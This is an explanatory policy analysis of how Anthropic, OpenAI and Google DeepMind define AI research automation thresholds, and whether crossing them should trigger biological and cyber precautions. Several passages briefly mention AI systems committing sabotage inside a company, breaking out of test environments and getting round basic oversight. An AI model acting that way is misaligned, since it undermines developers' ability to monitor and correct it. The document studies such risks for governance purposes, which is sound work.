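# What crossing an AI research automation threshold should trigger in other risk domains

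## Why automated AI research matters for biological and cyber risk

In a safety framework, an AI developer publishes which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when one of its models has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, each have one. The frameworks divide severe harms into risk domains, such as biological and chemical weapons or cyberattack. All three companies also track their models' ability to do AI research, and so to speed up the creation of the next models. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for this capability, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

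A developer whose AI crosses a research automation threshold has to deal with the risks of automated research itself. The developer may also have to act on biological and cyber risk, because faster AI research could bring dangerous abilities in those domains sooner.

### If this capability, then these precautions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the twelve policies cover automated AI research. Meta's and G42's cover only biological or chemical threats and cyberattacks.

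California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow some kind of framework. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic handle such legal duties in separate documents, and both companies can rewrite their main frameworks when they choose. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, is the ninth version in under three years. Version 2 of OpenAI's main framework dates from April 2025, and the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change that framework too.

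A framework operates through if-then commitments. The "if" is a capability threshold, a described level of ability that the developer compares with test results and other evidence about a model. The "then" is a set of precautions that the developer promises to have in place before it goes further. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI requires deployment safeguards, which stop users from misusing the model, before it releases the model to outsiders. It also requires security controls around the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI commits to halting further development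 until it has specified adequate precautions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) restated the general rule that progress past each successive threshold should require a demonstration that the safeguards suffice.

Most of these commitments apply only within one risk domain, because developers trace a path by which a model could lead to a particular harm and then choose precautions that block that path. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines its critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model needs for such a path, and lists only the precautions that each level calls for. The paths differ between domains. When Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025, it explained that the biological danger it was concerned about came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards,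 while the danger in automated research came from AI systems committing sabotage inside the company. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens would not prevent sabotage in a research codebase. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also sets out Anthropic's current commitments threshold by threshold.

Under a cross-domain trigger, crossing a threshold in one risk domain would require action in another. OpenAI already has a rule close to this. When a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend (misaligned behaviour) before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its test environment could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. Its framework has no similar rule linking research automation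 to biology. At the lower of its two levels for AI self-improvement, the framework calls for security controls but adds no requirements in the biological or cyber categories.

### From faster research to the next threshold

The argument for a trigger is that as AI systems do more of the work of AI research, capabilities improve faster and models reach the next biological and cyber thresholds sooner. The people who test for those thresholds and build the safeguards then have less time to do their work, which is a problem unless that work has sped up by as much.

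As a hypothetical example, suppose that two biological thresholds are twelve months apart at the old pace of progress, and that the safeguards for the higher one take nine months to build. The developer finishes with three months to spare. If the pace of progress doubles but safeguard work does not speed up, the gap shrinks to six months and the safeguards are three months late.

All three developers accept some version of this. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that automated AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its table, and more, "develop very quickly". Google DeepMind calls the capability a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for several routes to severe harm, including misuse. For the higher of its two self-improvement levels, OpenAI says that a major acceleration "could rapidly increase the rate at which new capabilities and risks emerge".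 It adds that its current oversight practices might then fail to identify and reduce the new risks, which closely matches the fourth step.

There is now some evidence for the first two steps. On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a general capability index had grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still controlled the process. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives a wider range for METR's overall conclusion, roughly 1.3 to 3. These figures cover one company, and because they describe general capability, they do not show whether skill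 in biology or hacking rose at the same pace.

Automating AI research does not guarantee faster overall progress. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic considered a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays flat, and decided that this would not cross its AI research automation threshold. In that case, the next biological threshold would arrive no sooner than past trends suggest, even with AI doing much of the work.

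It is harder to judge whether testers and safeguard builders will run short of time. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, and hopes that its monitoring, alignment and security measures will then grow along with the models they guard. If that works, the shortage in the example above largely disappears. Anthropic has sounded less sure. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, it warned in its share-offering documents that AI could speed up model development beyond the company's ability to develop, test and put in place suitable safety measures. Companies use such documents to list whatever might go wrong, so the warning is not a forecast. But Zinner found that Anthropic had also admitted failing to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A developer that notices an acceleration late has already lost some of the time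 that a trigger should protect.

### The present model and its successors

Automated AI research could increase biological and cyber risk in two ways. The first is that outsiders might misuse the existing model or steal its weights. A model that is good at AI research is worth stealing even if its own biological knowledge is modest, because the thief can use it to build a stronger model. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for recommending tighter security at its research thresholds, saying that unrestricted access could help a threat actor progress to more powerful models and other critical capabilities. At the lower of its two research levels, it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's working systems, so a thief with only the weights would get less of it. It does not make this qualification at the level of full automation, where it fears that anyone with enough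 computing power could get far beyond the other thresholds in a short time.

The other danger comes from the stronger models that the present one helps to build. A developer cannot add filters to models that do not exist yet or secure their weights, but it can test earlier, prepare safeguards before it needs them, or slow down. OpenAI applies this logic within its self-improvement category. It treats the lower level as the point by which it must have made real progress on the safety and security investments that the higher level will require.

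Successor models also appear inside the company first. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs finished in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. A company can therefore use its own models internally (internal deployment) that are well ahead of anything the public sees. A rule that takes effect only at public release would miss part of the danger.

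Anthropic's declaration of 10 November is a case of the second danger without much of the first. Anthropic based it on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The trigger can therefore occur when no existing model poses more biological or cyber risk than before. Testing Mythos 5.2's successors earlier would make more sense as a response than strengthening the filters on Mythos 5.2 itself.

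### Why other capabilities may lag

The main doubt about the argument is that faster AI research may not raise every capability equally. Anthropic's own reasoning lends this some support, since it evaluates automation in AI research before other fields partly because that work "likely plays to AI systems' current strengths" and partly because it is easier to assess. Code can be tested within minutes, but much of biology cannot. A model that improves greatly at machine learning engineering may improve only slightly at virology.

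Productivity gains also shrink before they show up as research progress. Anthropic cautions that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress. In METR's figures, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, while measured progress had not quite doubled (1.9 times). The comparison is loose because the 12 comes partly from informal polls about a recent model and the 1.9 covers a whole year. Still, anyone who uses staff productivity to predict when the next biological threshold will arrive will probably expect it too early.

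Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers design, validation, formulation and dissemination, and much of that is physical laboratory work. Automating AI research does not make cultures grow faster, and a failed experiment still takes as many days as it did before. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress, but it was studying AI development rather than wet laboratories. thezvi also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

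How much slow laboratory work reduces the risk depends on what limits weapon makers. Anthropic identifies scarce human expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons and bases its threshold on whether a model could substitute for that expertise. If that is right, a model can cross the threshold however slow laboratory work is, and the slowness only delays an attack once the model has the capability. If hands-on skill is the main barrier instead, the next biological threshold may be further off than a general capability index suggests. Slow laboratory work also delays testing, because a trial of whether a model helps people at the bench takes as long as the bench work itself, and models keep improving in the meantime.

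Little of this applies to cyberattack, where the tools are software, the skills overlap with those of an AI engineer, and feedback comes fast. The argument for a cross-domain trigger is therefore stronger for cyberattack than for biology, at least on how soon capabilities arrive. However, Google DeepMind expects automated cyber defence and social adaptation to reduce some of the harm, so it recommends less costly security for its cyber level than for its research levels.

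### Which thresholds came first

Biological risk still came first, followed by cyber risk and then research automation. The first models OpenAI assessed under version 2 of its framework, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach the High level in any of its three categories. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on ASL-3, a stricter set of protections against chemical and biological weapons, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had still not crossed the research automation threshold it used at the time. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest level OpenAI defines. Anthropic's declaration on research automation followed ten weeks later.

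An automation trigger that takes effect now would come too late to warn of the current risk levels. It could only warn of the next ones up, and the frameworks don't define all of those. For chemical and biological risk, Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a higher level, for weapons that do not yet exist. For cyber risk, a developer that wants to prepare for the next threshold would first have to define one. OpenAI has no level above Critical, Google DeepMind defines a single critical level, and the table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no row for cyberattacks, which are covered only by the words "and more".

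Five responses could follow from a cross-domain trigger:

- The developer could test biological and cyber capabilities more often, so that a fast-improving line of models does not pass a threshold between two rounds of tests.
- It could raise deployment safeguards and security in every risk domain at once, without waiting for each domain's own threshold.
- It could require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and make that case cover biological and cyber harm.
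- It could notify governments and outside reviewers, who might otherwise learn of the acceleration only when a new model comes out.
- It could pause or slow development to give testers and safeguard builders time to catch up, much as OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security.

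## How each developer decides that the threshold has been crossed

None of these responses can begin until the developer decides that it has crossed its research automation threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI define that threshold so differently that one company could declare a crossing while another, improving its models at the same rate, would still be far from its own highest level.

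### The definitions

Anthropic's threshold broadly covers AI systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, and it counts either of two situations as a crossing.

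In one, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration", all of the following have to hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the normal rate. It uses two baselines, and the pace has to double both: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
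- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, as opposed to hiring, extra computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A footnote defines doubled progress as two normal years of progress in one. If a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold. In a year of doubled progress, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold, because the gains multiply.

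Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve much less. In the footnote's example, better research directly improves only the algorithms. If doubling productivity also doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve 3 × 3 = 9-fold in a year. With compute still tripling, the total would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of progress at the normal rate. To reach 81-fold with the same compute, researchers would have to improve algorithms 27-fold, which means making three years of algorithmic progress in one. Even the 27-fold total is generous, since Anthropic points out that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress.

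The distinction between progress in AI capabilities and researchers' productivity is fairly new. In February 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers noticed that this could mean either. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities.

Google DeepMind has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use in AI development has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Google DeepMind does not quantify "substantially". A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. This level resembles Anthropic's replacement test but is stricter on cost, since Anthropic would count models that cost five times as much as its staff.

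OpenAI also has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. It meets that definition if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would shrink to four weeks. That implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

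| Developer and level | What the developer has to find | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Ability |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation | Progress, observed or expected |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Progress already made |
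| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do the work of any Google AI research team at about the same cost | Ability |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Effect on staff |
| OpenAI, Critical ("leading") | An agent outperforms human research scientists | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical ("lagging") | A new generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Progress already made |

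The developers' thresholds are far apart. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate, is close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling and would probably count as substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's wording. It is less than half the fivefold speedup that OpenAI's lagging indicator requires, although the baselines do not match exactly. At five times the earlier rate, a twelve-month gap between two biological thresholds shrinks to about ten weeks, so a cross-domain trigger that waited for OpenAI's lagging indicator would leave testers and safeguard builders almost no time.

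OpenAI is rewriting its framework after Astra approached the Critical cyber level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and it may redraw its levels in the process. Both self-improvement definitions are also due for review, because they compare current work with work in 2024.

### Ability and progress as evidence

An ability test measures what a model can do, while a progress test measures how fast AI has already improved. Developers can use progress tests for research automation because the research is their own. Google DeepMind says that for misuse, it must allow for outsiders who work harder than its testers to draw out a dangerous capability. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into machine learning research than Google does, so it may treat its own rate of progress as evidence of whether its research levels have been reached.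 Developers have no comparable record for biology, since they cannot reasonably wait to see whether attacks become more common.

A progress test produces a result late, because a developer can benchmark a model only once it exists, and one good model is not enough to establish a trend. Once the trend is clear, the developer still has to work out whether AI caused it.

The delay uses up the time that a cross-domain trigger is supposed to protect. In the earlier example, the two biological thresholds are twelve months apart and the safeguards need nine months of work, so at the old pace the developer could wait three months before starting. If the pace doubles, the higher threshold is only six months away. A developer that knows this immediately can start that day and finish three months late, while one that keeps to the old timetable starts in month three and finishes six months late. If the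 developer needs six months of results to confirm the doubling, confirmation arrives on the day a model reaches the threshold, too late to bring the work forward.

OpenAI's lagging indicator involves a delay because the pace must be sustained for "several months." If that means three months, a developer producing a generation every four weeks would produce about three new generations before it could say that the threshold had been crossed. Those generations would represent around fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate.

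Anthropic's decision seems to have come after a similar delay. Its capability scores began to climb faster around October 2025, and the company declared its threshold met thirteen months later. At 1.9 times the old rate, those thirteen months contain nearly 25 months of earlier progress, or about a year extra. This probably overstates how late the decision was, because METR found that AI's contribution grew over the period, and the pace may not have been close to double at the start. Still, a tester who used the old trend in October 2025 to plan a year of biological evaluations would have planned for less capable models than the ones that arrived.

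Ability tests could give earlier warning than progress tests, since a developer can run them before anyone has used the model for a year of research. But the ability tests in these frameworks are so demanding that a model may well meet them later than the progress tests, because it can double the speed of research long before it can replace the researchers. Zinner notes that in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. A day later, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on its rate of progress, which it would not have done if replacement had been the only test.

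Because Anthropic's definition includes the words "or expect", a developer can also avoid the delay by forecasting a doubling and acting before the benchmarks confirm it, as Anthropic did in November. However, this leaves outsiders with much less to check. Zinner found that the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner also points out that METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. An uncheckable forecast is a tolerable basis for a trigger that only requires precautions, because a company has little reason to burden itself by mistake. It is a poor basis for concluding that the threshold will not be crossed, because a developer could just as easily forecast slower progress and nobody outside could contradict it.

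### The July 2026 revision

Anthropic has changed its research automation threshold several times since adding it in October 2024, when it explained that rapid advances might outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.1, in April 2026, had a single threshold with the two routes described above, but the comparison was easier to satisfy because Anthropic compared actual progress only with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions.

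Version 3.4, in July, made the threshold harder to cross in two ways. It added the second baseline, the fastest rate seen in practice. It also replaced the condition that a continuing trend "could lead" to greater acceleration with the condition that this "seems likely".

The numbers in the footnote show what difference the second baseline makes. If a chip shortage stopped compute from growing while AI tools doubled the pace of algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year, effective compute would still grow ninefold, as in earlier years. Without the AI tools, it would grow only threefold. A ninefold gain is two successive threefold gains, so the comparison in version 3.1 would show that the pace of progress had doubled. Version 3.4 also compares the gain with those of earlier years, and that comparison would show no acceleration.

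Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems, but concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". It explains that if other factors were offsetting AI's effect on the pace of progress, and kept doing so, there could be a strong argument for expecting that pace to hold steady instead of accelerating further.

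The revised comparison is mostly right for a trigger meant to protect other domains. As long as the overall pace is steady, biological and cyber testers have as much time as before, so a trigger would add work without saving time.

The first of two weak points is that the factor holding progress back may disappear. In the example, if the chip shortage ended and compute tripled again, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year. Progress would jump to one and a half times its old pace as soon as the new chips were running, but the threshold, which requires 81-fold growth, would still not be met. A developer that tracked only the overall pace would get no warning. One that also published its estimate of how much AI was contributing would at least let its biological and cyber teams see how much progress could speed up once the shortage ended.

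The other weak point is the phrase "aggregate capabilities", because the average pace of progress can hold steady while one domain speeds up. For example, AI tools that are strong at software could improve a model's hacking while its progress elsewhere slows. A trigger for cyber risk would work better if the developer separately measured how fast cyber capabilities improve.

Under the second baseline, faster past progress also raises the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that the speed-up of 2025 came from factors other than AI. If Anthropic counts that period as progress without significant AI help, and the period lasted three generations, later progress must be twice as fast to cross the threshold, even though testers in other domains are already coping with the faster pace of 2025.

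### What the companies and METR have concluded so far

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force for automating entry-level research. Anthropic admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model. This is a useful precedent for other domains because it shows that a developer can take a precaution when it can't rule out a crossing, before it is sure that one has happened. Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

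Anthropic argued in a February risk report that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research in any field. METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one together in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

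Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's first since it revised the threshold, rated the risk from automated research as low. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated and that the rating came with noticeably less conviction. When a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the score no longer shows how far it is from a higher level of ability. Saturation therefore pushes developers away from ability tests and towards measures of progress, which take longer to give an answer.

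In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, disagreed about how far below two it was. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

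A figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 shows little more than that the company was near the threshold. METR's later estimate also cannot establish whether the rate of progress has doubled, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold. In the footnote's terms, 1.5 times the normal rate is a 27-fold yearly gain in effective compute, and 2.8 times is about 470-fold. Biological and cyber testers would need quite different schedules for these two rates.

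Another Anthropic figure drew more attention than these. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts how the company's critics have seized on the number. It calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and because the share of work AI leads does not measure the speed of progress. If 26% of research time vanished and the rest took as long as before, the same work would take 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect may be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, but a sharp rise in the share is compatible with Anthropic's finding that progress had not doubled.

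Estimates of the speed-up rose through the autumn, partly because they included more models. thezvi cites a figure of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and roughly 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. METR arrived at 1.9 by including Anthropic's recent unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. An outsider who follows only public releases may therefore miss a crossing.

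METR also had to decide what caused the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic's condition about the cause is easy to satisfy, but it is less clear whether progress has doubled.

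Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others accelerate too. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, and promised that an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy would follow within weeks.

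Anthropic's official position changed quickly. On 26 October its share-offering documents contained no claim that it was near the threshold. On 2 November it added that internal estimates indicated it might "imminently meet" the threshold, while maintaining that no current model had done so and that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). METR published its report on 5 November. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as reading the report to show that Anthropic had already crossed the dramatic-acceleration line. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met and, as Zinner noticed, removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. Two days later Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone waiting to act on the declaration had to follow revisions to the share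 prospectus.

The declaration also left the consequences open. Anthropic said it was still assessing the underlying data and evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a milestone that is not in its framework. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. An intern that works under direction falls well short of the superhuman research scientist in the Critical definition. It is less clear whether the intern meets the definition of High, because that depends on how much the model helps every researcher, which can't be determined from the length of the tasks it can complete. OpenAI also gave Astra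 a Critical rating in September 2026, but that rating was for cybersecurity.

Comparing the companies' labels is therefore risky. If the true productivity gain were even half the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported, the company's best internal model would be helping them more than one mid-career assistant could, and it would very likely rate as High under OpenAI's wording. Anthropic's framework has no such level, so the company made no determination from the same evidence until it judged that its overall progress was set to double.

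### Lower thresholds set in advance

Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold may come too late or be too hard to measure, and writes that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding precautions. It has not added any for automated research. Its 2025 threshold for entry-level research was similar, in that it came well before a doubling of progress, but the tables in versions 3.1 and 3.4 no longer include it.

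An older Anthropic rule shows how a lower threshold might work for other domains. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) into a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint prompted further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but did not automatically trigger stricter protections. Anthropic made the change because it no longer thought that abilities at the original level justified those protections. Early thresholds will often give false alarms of this kind, which a developer can tolerate if the response is to start preparing.

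Among the current definitions, OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is the closest to a lower threshold. It depends on how much a model helps ordinary research, which a developer could estimate by having staff do comparable tasks with and without the model. Such a trial takes weeks, so the developer does not have to wait for several generations of models. Self-reported gains would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic's twelvefold figure is far from its measured progress.

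Google DeepMind introduced two Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to catch significant risks below its critical levels. A model reaches the first, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. It reaches the second, which covers stealth and belongs to the research and misalignment category, if Google DeepMind cannot rule out that, without further precautions, the model could get round basic oversight well enough to significantly undermine human control. Neither level measures the speed of research, so a model could accelerate AI development a great deal without reaching either. The first still gives a developer whose research is accelerating something to watch for before the critical biological level, but there is no tracked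 level for cyberattack.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below each critical level, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It may adjust these thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. This is close to a cross-domain trigger, since faster research could lead the company to lower the alert threshold for biology or cyberattack. But the adjustment is optional, and the company can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the critical level still distant.

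A simpler kind of early threshold would depend on how the company uses its models. Anthropic already has a rule like this for its Risk Reports, which must cover any model that, by the report's coverage date, it is using internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A company can check this in its own records, without estimating how much progress it would have made without AI. But AI can speed up research considerably while people remain in charge, as METR found at Anthropic, so a usage threshold for other domains would have to start lower, perhaps at the point where AI leads a fixed share of research. Someone other than the company's own models would need to rate that share.

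In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds that all developers would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. A developer can calculate it while a model is still in training, well before the model has contributed to any research. But it has serious gaps as a warning for other domains. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning an attack by reasoning for longer, with no change in its perplexity. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so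 outsiders cannot verify them.

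## Testing biological and cyber capabilities more often

The mildest response for a developer that has crossed its research automation threshold, or expects to, is to test for biological and cyber capabilities more often. More frequent tests don't restrict anyone, and they shorten the time the developer relies on an old result.

### How far a model can move between tests

The distance a model can cover unseen depends on the interval between tests and the speed of progress:

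growth between tests = (yearly growth factor)^(interval in years)

Anthropic's footnote defining doubled progress gives two example rates of yearly growth in effective compute, 9-fold at the normal pace and 81-fold at twice that pace. If a developer tests every six months, effective compute grows 3-fold between tests at the normal rate (the square root of 9) and 9-fold at the doubled rate (the square root of 81). To keep growth between tests at 3-fold under the doubled rate, the developer would have to test every three months.

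| Time between tests | Growth at the 9-fold rate | Growth at the 81-fold rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 12 months | 9-fold | 81-fold |

Whatever the starting rate, multiplying the pace of progress divides the safe interval between tests by the same factor. At METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, a six-month interval would shrink to about 3.2 months. The ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give 4 and 2.1 months. At the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator, the developer would have to test about every five weeks.

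In the earlier example, doubling the rate of progress leaves only six months between two biological thresholds. If the developer still tested every six months, a model could pass the lower threshold just after one round of tests and a successor could reach the higher one by the next. The developer would then discover both crossings in the same round.

A developer could also test whenever effective compute has grown 4-fold since the last round, instead of on a fixed schedule. That would happen about every 7.6 months at the 9-fold annual rate and about every 3.8 months at the 81-fold rate. Testing would become more frequent as growth sped up, without testers having to wait for anyone to declare that research had accelerated. This is an advantage because Anthropic's declaration came thirteen months after its scores began to climb faster.

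The 4-fold gain is hard to measure because a developer knows how much computing power it used but has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved. If computing power triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a rule that counted only computing power would require a test every fifteen months, even if algorithmic progress sped up. A sensible rule would therefore require a test at every 4-fold gain or every three months, whichever comes first.

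These figures are illustrations. Effective compute is an imperfect guide to biological or cyber skill, because a model can improve at one much faster than at the other, and nobody knows how much effective compute it takes to reach a given threshold. A model can also become more dangerous with no further training. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better prompts and better software for using it. Models already on the market therefore need retesting, which a rule based on training would never trigger.

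The formula also leaves out the time a test takes. If a test takes two months and a round starts every six months, a developer may wait eight months to learn that a model has passed a threshold. If the pace of progress doubles, the developer has to cut that wait to four months, which means starting a round every two months rather than every three, as halving the interval would suggest. If the test takes more than four months, testing more often cannot shorten the wait enough.

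### When the three developers test

None of the three frameworks requires new biological or cyber tests because a model has crossed the research automation threshold. Google DeepMind comes closest, since it alone names the speed of progress as a reason to test more. If progress erodes its safety buffer, Google DeepMind can adjust its alert thresholds and "may" also run its early warning evaluations more often. This provision covers every domain, including biology and cyberattacks, and does not depend on a declaration about automated research. But it is optional, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for the buffer or the rate of progress that would erode it.

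Google DeepMind ordinarily schedules its assessments around releases. It carries out a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model to outsiders, although it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as one to a small group of trusted testers. For later versions, it first checks whether the model's abilities have changed materially, using evidence such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if they have and it believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. General benchmarks are a weak basis for this check, because a version that improved a lot in virology and very little elsewhere might not be examined further unless Google DeepMind also ran the lighter automated tests that its framework allows at this stage.

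OpenAI also ties testing to events, and its rules set no calendar interval. It measures biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities for every deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks it has not already addressed. These deployments include all frontier models meant for release, as well as agentic systems (AI that carries out long tasks on its own) used only inside the company, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. They also include updates that bring unexpectedly large gains and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company selects a version to test during development.

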